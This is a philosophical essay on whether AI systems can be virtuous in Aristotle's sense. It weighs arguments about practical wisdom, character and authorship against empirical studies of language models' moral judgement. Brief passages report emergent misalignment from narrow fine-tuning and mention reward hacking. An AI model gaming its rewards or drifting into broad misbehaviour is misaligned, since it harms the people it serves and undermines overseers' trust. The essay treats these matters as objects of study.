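Feelings alone would not make the delivery robot virtuous. The passer-by who saves a child because her wealthy father is watching has feelings, but he does not act for the right reason. Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) think that present machines also do not act for the right reasons, and that they lack the practical wisdom to see what a situation requires.

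They discuss a rescue much like this one, in which a person, a social robot or a stone rolling down a mountainside might knock the child out of a vehicle's path. A robot that has to work out for itself what protecting children requires may act more like the person than the stone, they think. But they also use a distinction that Crisp had drawn earlier, between doing what a virtuous person would do and doing it *virtuously*. Their argument that machines never act virtuously runs roughly as follows:

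1. To act virtuously, an agent must do the right thing, for the right reasons, in the right circumstances.
2. An agent acts for the right reasons only if those reasons have become part of its way of being, so that they move it without its having to check each time whether they are good ones.
3. Judging the circumstances takes practical wisdom, which comes from experience of life and which no set of rules can capture.
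4. AI systems decide by mathematical calculation from their training data, so their reasons are not part of them in this way.
5. AI systems have only "functional" practical wisdom, meaning that they can produce the right answer without understanding the situation.
6. So AI systems can behave as a virtuous person would, but they cannot act virtuously.

(They also argue that machines lack a firm character, which is a separate problem.)

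The conclusion covers only present and near-future systems. Constantinescu and Crisp leave open that machines might be virtuous in the distant future, perhaps if they could weigh their own goals and happiness against other people's and set their own priorities. They add that a virtuous agent must be able to go wrong, and ask whether we are ready to meet vicious robots.

They concede that AI may already meet, or soon meet, two of Aristotle's conditions: acting with knowledge, and choosing the act for its own sake. This fits badly with the rest of their argument. If the robot chose to save the child for the sake of saving her, it is hard to see what was wrong with its reason. They need to say that even a good reason, freely chosen, isn't enough until it has become part of the agent, and most of their argument depends on what that involves.

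### The inner condition comes back

Constantinescu and Crisp first include the right feelings among the requirements of virtue, and they think machines obviously fail this requirement. But they expect defenders of machine virtue to call it too demanding and unreasonably anthropocentric. They admit these defenders may be right, so they set feelings aside and look only at what a virtuous person does. By the end, they acknowledge that they are relying on an inner dimension again, because they think even the outward side of virtue depends on it.

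The new inner requirement closely resembles the one they set aside. They follow the philosopher Julia Annas in holding that there is something it is like to be a good person, and a note explains that they mean this as a claim about feelings or experience, not about how the agent functions. A machine that felt nothing would therefore fail to act for the right reasons for much the same reason that it would fail to have the right feelings. Anyone who agrees with Semler that an agent can respond to moral reasons without feeling anything is unlikely to be persuaded.

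In a further reply to the charge of anthropocentrism, Constantinescu and Crisp suggest that Aristotelian virtue may simply be anthropocentric, in which case AI would be limited to the less demanding goal of behaving well.

This would answer the objection that Aristotle has been misread, but not the objection that the condition is unfair, because a theory can have an unfair condition built into its main terms. Groff and Symons point out in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that Aristotle's own models of human flourishing were wealthy, intelligent and able-bodied Greek men. An Athenian who told a woman that she could not, by definition, be fully virtuous might have been reporting an unfair theory correctly. Modern Aristotelians have dropped the restriction to men, since courage and fairness don't depend on being a man, and they still count as Aristotelians.

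Constantinescu and Crisp could offer a better defence, since they also say that we care about what people are like, not just what they do. This explains why the greedy passer-by's motive matters. But he and a decent man want different things, and the difference would show if the father were away on business. So the defence supports requiring the right motive, but it leaves open whether the motive must also be *felt*.

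Their claims about virtue have to be assessed differently from their claims about machines. No experiment could show whether good reasons have to be part of an agent's way of being, or whether wisdom goes beyond rules. But whether AI systems can pick out what matters in a situation depends partly on the systems, which have changed a great deal since 2022.

AI systems do decide by calculation, but that proves little about whether they can deliberate ethically. Scientists might one day describe everything a brain does mathematically, and that wouldn't mean its owner had only ever been doing sums. Constantinescu and Crisp say that ethical deliberation differs from mathematical deliberation because it considers the particular circumstances of particular people. But a system that works by arithmetic may still be considering those circumstances, just as a love letter stored as a string of numbers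 is still about love.

### Ethics that nobody can write down

The idea that no rules can capture practical wisdom has been used to argue for something much stronger than Constantinescu and Crisp's conclusion. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wrote about weapons that choose their own targets, and they wanted an objection that no improvement in technology could remove. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument like this:

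1. Autonomous weapons can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that people could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

The uncodifiability thesis is the claim that moral judgement cannot be codified. *Principlism, Uncodifiability and the Problem of Specification* defines it as the claim that nobody can fully spell out how moral properties relate to non-moral ones. The best-known statement is the philosopher John McDowell's 1979 argument that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. For example, "return what you borrow" is a good rule until the owner of a borrowed axe comes for it drunk and furious. We could add "unless the owner is dangerous", but then he might need the axe to free someone from a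 burning car.

Purves and his co-authors leave open what moral judgement requires instead of rules. It might be phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and views of particular cases until they fit together. They argue only that a programmed machine could have none of these, and that if they are right, this will be true of every future machine.

The thesis about ethics is plausible. The claim about machines is much weaker, and *Should we stop killer robots?* argues that Purves and colleagues spend little time defending it. It objects that a machine can learn from many sample cases, so its designers never have to state the principles it ends up with. Most children learn to tell a sincere compliment from a sarcastic one, though nobody can write down complete rules for doing so. Constantinescu and Crisp similarly say that the picture of a machine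 following a list of rules is too simple for systems that learn.

A defender could reply that a trained system is still a finite set of numbers and a procedure for using them, so if no finite procedure captures ethics, no amount of training will help. This version of the argument does apply to systems that learn from examples, but it seems to apply to people too. A human brain is finite, and a child learns what kindness requires from a finite number of cases. If she can then judge new cases well without a complete code, finite resources don't prevent good judgement.

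The defender might then say that human understanding isn't a procedure. That may be true, but it is a claim about minds, and it would exclude machines even if all of ethics could be written as a short list of rules.

Purves and colleagues have a second objection, which survives this criticism better. Suppose, to borrow the figures in *Should we stop killer robots?*, that a human soldier picks the wrong target 20% of the time and an autonomous weapon 5% of the time. Purves and colleagues would still object to using the weapon because it doesn't act for the right reasons. They apply the same standard to people, since they would also object to a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to war, even well-behaved ones. They accept, however, that a weapon could be so much better than human soldiers that using it would be justified.

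This objection is consistent, but it assumes that machines can't treat anything as a reason. On one account that Purves and colleagues mention, treating something as a reason means that it strikes you as salient when you think about what to do. If that has to be a conscious experience, the objection again depends on consciousness. If it only means that the consideration gets your attention and affects your decision, we can test whether a machine can do this.

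### Groff and Symons's nice teenager

Groff and Symons initially concede more to machines than Purves and his colleagues do. They grant, for the sake of argument, that a machine could become as good as a nice adolescent. They take this standard from Rosalind Hursthouse, who asked what a morally mature adult has that nice adolescents lack. Such adolescents want to do the right thing and usually do it, because good habits are enough in most situations. Since habits are regular, Groff and Symons think a system trained on many praiseworthy decisions might acquire something similar, though without the feelings.

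They deny that such a system could be wise. A wise person knows when to break a rule and what to do instead. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is at a conference. Then you get the chance to see Primus, a rock band you have wanted to hear live all your life, but you would have to stay away overnight. Groff and Symons think that at least some of us would forgive you for going. A teenager might bang his fist on the table and insist that a promise is a promise, and they expect that a machine would be just as unable to weigh the promise against the concert. (A wise person might also think of asking a neighbour to water the geraniums.)

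Their main argument concerns conflicts between principles. A hospital might train a system both to respect individual patients and to distribute resources fairly, and these aims can conflict. They ask whether, if a third set of training examples teaches the system which aim takes priority, the resulting ability would also need to be ranked against the other two.

This regress threatens a system only if it learns each principle separately and then needs another one to combine them. Nurses learn respect and fairness together, by treating patients to whom they owe both and seeing how more experienced colleagues handle cases where the two conflict. A machine could also learn from whole cases. It might learn to weigh the principles badly, but that would be an ordinary mistake, not the start of a regress. If the regress did affect everything that learns, it would affect nurses too. Groff and Symons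 avoid this by saying that a wise human being has the power of practical wisdom "by stipulation", but it is then unclear why nobody could stipulate the same for a machine.

More fundamentally, Groff and Symons argue that practical wisdom is not a regular pattern of behaviour. A wise person reliably finds the right course of action, but that is the only regular thing about her, and no description of the form "in circumstances *x*, do *y*" captures how she does it. By contrast, everything a trained system does follows from probabilities or rules. Groff and Symons accept that this commits them to a controversial view of human beings, since they argue that anyone who believes in practical wisdom must give up the idea that everything people do is ultimately a matter of regular sequences.

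So they apply their condition evenly, since they hold that wise people really do have a power that regularities can't describe. But someone who thinks that brains work in regular ways, as many scientists do, would have to conclude either that nobody is wise or that wisdom is compatible with regularity. Anyone who knows a wise person has good evidence against the first conclusion, and if the second is true, working in regular ways doesn't rule out wisdom in machines.

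Groff and Symons also say that busy or distracted adults find this kind of deliberation hard. If so, full practical wisdom is as rare as full virtue, and it would be fairer to compare their nice-teenager machine with an ordinary decent adult.

Some of their claims about machines are out of date. Their example of a trained system is Sparrow, a chatbot that Google DeepMind described in 2022 and trained to follow 19 rules. Sparrow could not decide between those rules when they conflicted. They predict that trained systems will be conformist, think in black and white, and fail to weigh competing considerations sensibly. Researchers can check these predictions without taking a view on powers and regularities.

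### Do language models follow the details that matter?

If a language model only matches patterns in wording, a small edit that transforms the ethics of a case should hardly affect its judgement, while a lot of irrelevant text might affect it considerably. A model that responds to the moral reasons should change its judgement after the small edit and ignore the irrelevant text. Testing for this difference is better than checking whether a model's verdicts agree with people's. Most evaluations have checked for agreement, which Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar suggest in *Beyond Verdicts* may be inadequate.

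*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a test of the first kind. The researchers reworded 30 moral scenarios so that they looked similar but meant something different, sometimes by changing a single letter. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". In another, someone always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average morality rating of 2.56. When "things for themselves" was changed to food for their children, the average fell to −0.32. GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, rated the original 3.70 and the new version 3.81.

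Here the model behaves as Groff and Symons predict. It apparently responded to the description of a responsible person who pays debts, but not to the hungry children. People also disagreed much more about the new version (standard deviation 2.34), while the model's ratings hardly varied. But this is one scenario and one small model, which was far from the best available even in 2025.

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes the opposite test. The researchers added text that had no bearing on the scenario and was positive, neutral or negative in tone. They then measured the average probability that each model gave to the answer "It's wrong":

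| Model | No added text | Positive text | Neutral text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.87% | 16.26% | 16.91% | 33.12% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.42% | 35.80% | 34.98% | 50.23% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.29% | 75.14% | 79.34% | 83.30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.00% | 32.19% | 35.48% | 32.82% |

An irrelevant sad story made Qwen3-4B almost three times as likely to condemn what someone had done. A person whose verdicts changed this much whenever she read something upsetting would be a poor judge. But the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models tested were very small. GPT-4.1, which is much larger, shifted by less than four percentage points after negative text and shifted more after neutral text, so the tone of the story can't fully explain its shift.

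*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and the most favourable to machines. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short cases about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, in settings that ranged from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first without distraction and then with one of five kinds of noise: a positive, neutral or negative story, irrelevant details within the case, or an unrelated earlier conversation.

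The researchers compared the lists using a program that turns text into a long series of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Two lists with the same meaning would score close to 1. For a baseline, they compared each model's lists for pairs of unrelated cases, which gave averages between 0.57 and 0.69. With noise, the eight models' lists scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average against their lists for the clean cases, and every model stayed well above its own average for unrelated cases. The measure can detect failure, since a much smaller model from 2024, included as a check, fell to about that baseline or below it in several conditions.

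The noise did change how many features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues think it affected how finely the models divided their answers rather than what they noticed, but can't rule out that some of the changes were moral. Scoring well above unrelated cases is also a fairly weak test, since a list that kept five minor features but dropped the most important one might still pass. Kilov and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient, because a model that gave the same vague list every time would score perfectly.

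Their result is more optimistic than that of *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), from which they took the idea of adding irrelevant details. It doesn't contradict the finding about distractors, though, because the distractor study measured verdicts, while the larger study measured which features the models noticed. A person can notice every relevant feature of a case and still let her mood determine how much weight she gives each one. Groff and Symons's doubts are mainly about weighing, so a test of noticing can't remove them.

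It isn't always clear which details *should* affect a moral judgement. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) presents dilemmas about breaking a rule, with small changes that leave the physical consequences the same. One version states the benefit of breaking the rule explicitly, and another replaces a stranger with a family member. A strict impartialist would think a model has gone wrong if it becomes more willing to break the rule for family. An Aristotelian might not, since Aristotle says that a virtuous person acts and feels rightly towards the right people, and we owe our parents some things that we don't owe strangers. A test like this can show which details change a model's judgement, but deciding whether they should takes a moral argument.

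Researchers can also look inside the models. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another, in 14 models. The researchers had located the heads that contribute most to moral judgements using prompts that contained the word "morally", so the heads might only have been reacting to that word. But on moral cases, these heads contributed 5.50 times as much as randomly chosen heads when the prompt asked for a judgement without using "morally", and 5.44 times as much when it included the word. This counts against one simple kind of pattern-matching, reacting to a cue word. The heads were almost as important for non-moral normative judgements, and the results don't show that they respond to good reasons.

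These results weaken Constantinescu and Crisp's claims about machines without refuting their conclusion. The better models of 2026 can pick out much of what matters in a written case, even among a lot of irrelevant text, and this is part of practical wisdom. It is less clear how well they weigh what they notice. The tests also don't show how the models act, and Kilov and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about practice from answers to written cases.

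### A promise that would hurt someone

Colin asks a letting agency for a former tenant's new address so that he can return some books. Nadia, who works there, promises to send it by the end of the day. When she opens the file, she reads in a note that the tenant, Leila, moved because Colin had threatened her. Nadia doesn't send the address. She tells Colin she is sorry but can't keep her promise, and offers to post the books to Leila herself.

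Now suppose that an AI agent answers the agency's messages, and that it makes the same promise, finds the same note and does exactly what Nadia did. The right reason for breaking the promise is that keeping it would put Leila in danger. If the agent merely matched a pattern, it responded to something that often accompanies this reason, such as the word "threatened". Several further facts would help to show which of these happened:

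- The agent keeps the promise when there is no danger, for instance when the note turns out to be about another tenant with the same name.
- It still refuses when only irrelevant details change, such as Colin's charming manner or a long complaint in the file about the boiler.
- It recognises the danger without the usual words. The file might say only that Leila has asked the agency not to tell anyone which town she lives in, and that Colin has rung eleven times under different names.
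- It gives the harm a sensible weight, so that it wouldn't break the promise just to spare Leila the trouble of writing a thank-you letter.
- It still takes the promise seriously, by apologising and finding another way to return the books.
- It refuses even if the agency rewards it for satisfied callers and nobody will read the exchange.
- Its explanation fits its conduct. If it says that it refused because of the danger to Leila, then disrupting whatever part of the system carries information about the danger should change its decision.

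No single test on this list would be enough. A system could keep its promise to the harmless Colin because it had learned that files without alarming words are safe. But it would be difficult for a system to pass all of them, across many different cases, without responding to the danger itself.

Nadia might not pass them. Perhaps she refused to give out Leila's address only because the agency had a policy against it. Or perhaps she disliked Colin's voice, and told herself afterwards that she had been thinking of Leila. We would normally give her the benefit of the doubt, and we couldn't repeat her afternoon with one detail changed, as we could a thousand times with the agent.

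It wouldn't count against Nadia if she had seen at once that she mustn't send the address. Constantinescu and Crisp themselves say that a virtuous person doesn't have to work out each time whether her reasons are good. An experienced person often recognises danger much as she recognises a face, and it would be odd to call this *mere* pattern-matching, because the pattern she has learned to recognise is danger. It would be just as odd to say this of a machine's quick recognition, if the machine is recognising danger.

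If the agent passed every test, Constantinescu and Crisp could still deny that it had acted virtuously, but their reason would have to be that it lacks experience or a firm character. And if Nadia was only following the policy, she did the right thing without acting on the danger to Leila, while the agent did act on it.

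## Can a character produced by training be the machine's own?

Suppose the letting agency's AI agent refused to send Colin the address because it recognised that Leila was in danger. This one decision, however well reasoned, would not show that the agent was virtuous. Aristotle also requires a virtuous act to come from a formed and stable character, and Constantinescu and Crisp deny that machines have one.

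People who doubt that a trained character can be the machine's own may object for different reasons. They may think its good conduct wouldn't last, like the kindness of a man who is kind only when drunk. They may think it has never lived through anything that could form a character. Or they may think its character belongs to the company that trained it, much as a hypnotist is the author of what his subject does on stage. These objections concern stability, history and authorship, and a machine could overcome one without overcoming the others.

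Not every theory of virtue supports all three complaints. Hurka counts a good attitude as a virtue even if it lasts only an afternoon, and Driver requires a virtue to produce good results, whoever instilled it. The complaints matter most to Aristotelians and to anyone else who thinks a virtue must be the agent's own.

### Do language models keep the same traits?

A model whose moral preferences were random would answer the same question differently each time. To check for this, researchers asked nine families of language models to rank five possible responses to each of seven ethical dilemmas, and then repeated the test. They scored the rankings for virtues such as courage and truthfulness against orderings that at least 95% of the people they consulted had confirmed. The models' rankings were on average 90.3% consistent between runs. The families differed most in courage, temperance and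 justice, so they weren't all giving the same safe answers.

This is good evidence that the models have steady preferences about these dilemmas. But a coward can also consistently rank the brave response first. Honesty and courage have to show in new situations, and in what an agent does as well as what it says.

Researchers working on "persona vectors" look for traits inside the models instead. While a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers describe a trait in ordinary words, record the model's states when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction that corresponds to the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Adding this direction to the model's state strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait, without further training. One group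 has made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe human personality.

A model's traits can be more than labels that observers attach to its answers, because something inside the model corresponds to them and affects what it does. Engineers can weaken these traits, but that alone doesn't show that the model lacks a firm character. A few glasses of whisky can make a gentle man less gentle, and we don't usually conclude that he was never gentle. Engineers can reach the basis of a model's traits more easily than anyone can reach the basis of ours. That makes the model easier to tamper with, but its traits might still be firm when nobody is tampering.

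A more worrying finding is emergent misalignment. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which this makes the model behave badly on a broad range of unrelated questions, though much worse on some than on others.

Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow lesson equally well with less damage elsewhere, but found no strong examples. They also found that a model's internal states before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. The training changed the model's internal states in overlapping ways on the narrow examples and the unrelated questions, which suggests that the lesson and the wider misbehaviour share something inside the model.

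This finding can support either side. Aristotle thought nobody could fully have one virtue without the others, because practical wisdom connects them. If a machine's conduct in one area were unconnected to its conduct elsewhere, it would have a collection of habits rather than a character. The spread of bad behaviour from one area to many suggests that models have something more general than separate habits, even if in this case it is closer to a vice.

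But a good character should survive some bad instruction. Most decent accountants would not become cruel to their children after a week's course in insurance fraud. Emergent misalignment may therefore show that a model's good character is too shallow to count.

Fine-tuning directly adjusts the network that produces a model's decisions, including any decision to reject what it is being taught. An accountant attending a course, by contrast, can decide that the lecturer is a crook and go home. In this respect fine-tuning is more like brain surgery than temptation, and we still call a woman honest even though a surgeon could change her. The finding that fine-tuning can change a model's character shows that this character is vulnerable to anyone who can retrain the model. It doesn't show how firm the character is when someone offers the model a bribe or a clever excuse, which seems closer to the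 firmness Aristotle had in mind.

### How stable are people?

Before demanding a steadier character from machines, we should look at how steady people are. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a man whom robbers have left by the road, and others about jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenters told some students they were late, some they were just on time, and some they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

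Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help, as did ten of the 22 who were on time, but only one of the ten who were late. Whether a student was about to talk about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference. The groups were small, so the exact proportions are unreliable, but few people would have guessed that hurry mattered so much.

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments like this one to argue against traditional ideas of character. If being a few minutes late can decide whether a trainee minister helps a sick man, perhaps he has no general trait of compassion. Doris suggested in *Lack of Character* (2002) that people have much narrower traits, such as being compassionate when they are in no hurry.

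Virtue ethicists have several replies. Some say virtue is rare, so it isn't surprising that most of the late students lacked it. Others say we can't learn much about anyone's character from one walk across a campus, since a virtue shows over years and in many ways. Rachana Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, objects that the critics treat a character trait as a tendency to behave in one fixed way, when virtue ethicists care about how a person reasons about her whole situation. The late students did have a reason to keep walking. Darley and Batson themselves point out that someone was waiting for them, and that some may have felt torn between two people who needed their help.

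These replies are all reasonable, but a critic of machines who uses one must accept what follows from it. If virtue is so rare that most seminarians lack it, machines aren't set apart because most of them lack it too. And if a student can still be compassionate after one bad afternoon, the critic can't treat one bad answer as proof that a model isn't honest.

A critic can still say that some kinds of instability are worse than others. A student who hurries past because he has promised to be somewhere is at least responding to a reason, while a model that changes its verdict because of an irrelevant sad story is not. The complaint is fair for models that do this, but people's moods also affect their judgement for no good reason. We have to compare how often and how badly people and models go wrong, and the result may differ from model to model.

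### Does virtue need a life behind it?

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that moral understanding comes from living a life, so stable good behaviour would not be enough to make a machine moral. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with a story called "Life-support".

Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack is a moral philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do whatever is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. He has left no instructions. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they continue, he will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and doesn't know what to do. He installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that can predict very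 accurately what a panel of experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

Sparrow thinks Adam's use of an app for moral advice is a caricature of moral reasoning. Nobody would call Brian shallow for using an app to work out the cost of a mortgage, because anyone who did the sum correctly would get the same answer. But a moral decision belongs to a particular person. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what *he* decided, however good the app's advice was.

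We can't learn much about machines from the story alone. Adam would have been just as shallow if he had rung a wise aunt, done what she told him without another thought and slept just as well. His fault is in how he treats the decision, and he could treat it that way with any adviser.

Sparrow bases his argument about machines on the view that people rightly pay more attention to some moral advisers than to others, even when they use the same words. Adam has reason to listen to a woman who has had to make his decision about her own mother, but her words would be banal printed on a tea towel. Her life, her face and her tone of voice show that she understands what is at stake and stands behind what she says. Sparrow argues that machines have no lives or faces of this kind, so they can be neither wise nor foolish. He also thinks a machine's decisions could not be decisions *for it* as Adam's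 is for him, because we can't make sense of a machine's life being blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with a different version of the story. An AI called Hal has spent so long with Adam that it can predict most of his choices. Adam must decide about his father soon but can't. He considers tossing a coin but finds that flippant. He realises that he knew his father better than anyone did, and wonders who knows Adam best. Hal works out from its data that he needs help and offers advice. On reflection, Adam agrees that Hal is best placed to help him, knowing that there is no perfect answer and that he will have to live with his decision. Gogoshin thinks we wouldn't criticise Adam here, and that even the message on a tea towel might be worth taking seriously.

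Gogoshin is right about Adam, but the new story mostly shows that Adam can use a machine responsibly. Hal's advice to Adam reflects the values of Adam and his father, and Gogoshin admits that Hal may have none of its own. A skilled biographer might give Adam similar help without being a good person. Gogoshin adds that if Hal could follow its own advice, there would be no obvious reason to rule it out as a moral agent. But following advice that reflects somebody else's values would not make Hal virtuous.

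The deeper problem with Sparrow's argument is that someone can be virtuous without having moral authority. A hermit nobody has met might be very wise. He has no authority with strangers, because they know nothing about his life, but they would discover his wisdom if they got to know him. A life like his may be our evidence for wisdom, or the usual way of acquiring it, without being part of what wisdom is.

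Copying lets us separate these. Suppose a delivery robot has worked in the same town for five years. At first it was clumsy with people, but it has gradually learned to notice when a customer who says she is fine needs help. One morning the company copies its software into a new robot. That afternoon the new robot sees that an old man is confused and stays with him until his daughter arrives. The old robot would have done the same for the same reasons.

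If the old robot is kind, it is hard to believe that the new one isn't, although the principle about origin doesn't settle this because it concerns only moral status. The new robot seems to lack something other than kindness. The customers owe it no thanks for the last five years, and it deserves no credit for the effort of learning. We make the same distinction with people. A woman who struggled for years to control her temper deserves credit that her naturally patient brother does not, but he may be just as patient.

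An Aristotelian could reply that the new robot does have a past, because its dispositions come from the old robot's practice. That seems reasonable, but it makes the demand for history much easier to meet, because the new robot no longer has to have done the practice itself.

### Practising virtue and being trained

Machine training might also count as a kind of practice. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, compare Aristotle's account of how people acquire virtues with reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. Aristotle says that nature gives us only the ability to receive the virtues, and that habit completes them. Berberich and Diepold similarly suggest that engineers first give a machine the ability to form dispositions, and then put it in an environment where it could learn good ones.

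They describe three kinds of feedback that could shape such a machine: other people's bad reactions when it does something wrong, its own reflection on its past actions, and its observation of moral exemplars, meaning people of outstanding character. For the last kind, they recommend a method that infers from someone's behaviour what she is probably trying to achieve, so that the machine can learn to pursue the same thing instead of just copying her movements. The machine would also have to learn where to look. On a crowded bus, for example, noticing an elderly woman is harder than deciding to give her your seat.

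Berberich and Diepold partly acknowledge the comparison's limits when they say at the start that they will not discuss whether a machine would have true morality or only simulate it. But for Aristotle, the purpose of habituation is to make someone truly virtuous. A boy may begin by sharing his sweets because his mother praises him, but he becomes generous only when he shares them for his friend's sake.

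A machine trained with rewards may still be able to take this step, because a disposition can aim at something other than what shaped it. Praise shaped the boy's generosity, but he may now be thinking only about his friend. Similarly, rewards may produce a machine that tries to help people, or one that tries to get rewards. Berberich and Diepold mention the second possibility as a danger, which researchers call reward hacking, where a machine gets a high score in a way its developers never intended. We can't tell which kind of machine we have just from knowing that it learned from rewards.

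In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, Stenseke (2022) built simple agents of this kind. A hundred of them live in BridgeWorld, a simulation with four islands around a central one. Food grows on only one of the outer islands at a time. Each day the agents cross a bridge to look for it, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. An agent in the water drowns unless another tries to save it, and the rescuer may drown too. Agents can also ask each other where the food is and beg for some when hungry.

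Each agent has three "virtues" (courage, generosity and honesty), each a number between −1 and +1. An agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the danger of the current, shares food if its generosity is above 0, and tells the truth about the food if its honesty is above 0. The numbers start at random. After each response, the program checks whether the agent got more of what it was designed to seek, and adjusts the relevant virtue accordingly. Stenseke tried three goals: an agent's own interests, praise from other agents, and a mixture of selfish and selfless ends. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of an "exemplar", which was any more successful agent with the same goal.

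The results below are average death rates over ten runs of 1,000 days. Lower is better.

| Agents' goal | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tested |
| Own interests | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise rather than blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The selfish agents learned to let others drown even when a rescue was safe, and to let them starve even when they had food to spare. Agents that sought praise learned to be so reckless and self-sacrificing that they did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing. The mixed goal produced the fewest deaths. Copying exemplars helped the agents with the mixed goal slightly but made the selfish agents much worse, because they took more successful selfish agents as their exemplars.

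This fits Aristotle's remark that playing the lyre produces both good and bad lyre-players. Practice makes a trait firm whether or not the trait is good. The praise-seekers also have a fault that Aristotle describes. He places courage between cowardice and recklessness, and they had far too little fear.

It would be a stretch to call any of these agents brave. Their courage is one number that they compare with another, and nothing in the simulation corresponds to caring about the agent in the water. Stenseke lists other limits, such as that each situation involves only one virtue, so honesty never conflicts with generosity. Stenseke (2021) had argued in *Artificial virtuous agents* that machine virtue is feasible only if designers stop trying to capture the full depth of virtue ethics' human-centred roots. That is a sensible engineering plan, but it leaves open whether the result is virtue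 or something useful that shares the name.

The agents also had no say in their goal. They learned how to get praise, but no experience could have led them to question whether praise was worth getting. That may be a better reason than their lack of a past for denying that their character was their own.

### Is design a kind of manipulation?

Suppose Xavier wants to hurt Zoe and uses Yusuf to do it. In one version, Xavier secretly arranges things so that every option open to Yusuf would hurt her, but Yusuf wants to hurt her anyway and picks one. Yusuf is still to blame. In another version, Xavier secretly changes Yusuf's mind so that he can't conceive of doing anything but hurting her. Yusuf still does what he wants, but it seems unfair to hold him responsible because Xavier made him want it.

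Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, uses a pair of cases like this to argue that machines are in Yusuf's second position. His argument is roughly this:

1. If others have covertly given someone the beliefs and desires from which he acts, he lacks the control that moral responsibility requires.
2. Designers give a machine the beliefs and desires from which it acts, so that it will achieve their goals.
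3. The machine is in the same position as a person whom others have covertly manipulated.
4. So the machine is not morally responsible for what it does.

Courtenage doesn't base this on consciousness, because he thinks responsibility doesn't require it. We hold companies responsible, though nobody thinks they feel anything. People design companies too, but he argues that companies can still be responsible because their human members have free will.

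He also considers two ways a machine might escape its design. It could make some choices at random, but then its designers would have decided that it should. Or it could rewrite its own program, but it would judge the changes by the standards in its original design, so it would never escape that design.

The argument is about responsibility, but it also gives reason to doubt that a trained machine can be virtuous. If Xavier had hypnotised Yusuf into giving Zoe a thousand pounds, we would hesitate to call Yusuf generous. This is partly because the hypnosis overrode his existing character, and because he would probably be furious if he found out. But training a new machine overrides no earlier character, and the machine might not object if it learned how its makers had trained it.

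Courtenage says that a machine is unaware of its design, just as a manipulated person is unaware of the manipulation. This isn't true of every machine now, since a language model can discuss the published documents that describe the character its developers wanted. But openness about the design doesn't alone make the character the machine's own, because someone who knows he has been brainwashed may still be unable to think differently.

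Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reach a similar conclusion from Aristotle's account of voluntary action. An action is voluntary if it originates in an agent who knows the particular circumstances, and forced if it originates outside the agent, who contributes nothing. They argue that everything in a machine comes from outside, including its power supply and its goals. A machine can choose the best means to a goal, but not the goal itself. They therefore think that its operations are closer to forced movements than to voluntary actions.

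The power supply is a poor example, since people get their energy from outside too. Aristotle's idea of a forced movement is something like a man being carried away by the wind. He explicitly rejects the idea that pleasant and noble things force us to act because they attract us from outside, since then everything we did would be forced. He asks whether the action comes from the agent's own desire, and doesn't require the agent to have produced that desire. This is why he can say that animals act voluntarily, even though a dog doesn't choose to like meat.

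People don't choose their ultimate goal either. Aristotle says that we deliberate about means rather than ends; a doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Sison and Redín treat flourishing as the final end of human life and a first principle that ethics takes for granted. They could reply, as Tabaczek does, that people have their end by nature while a machine gets its end from somebody else. But then their objection is about natural ends and no longer about choice.

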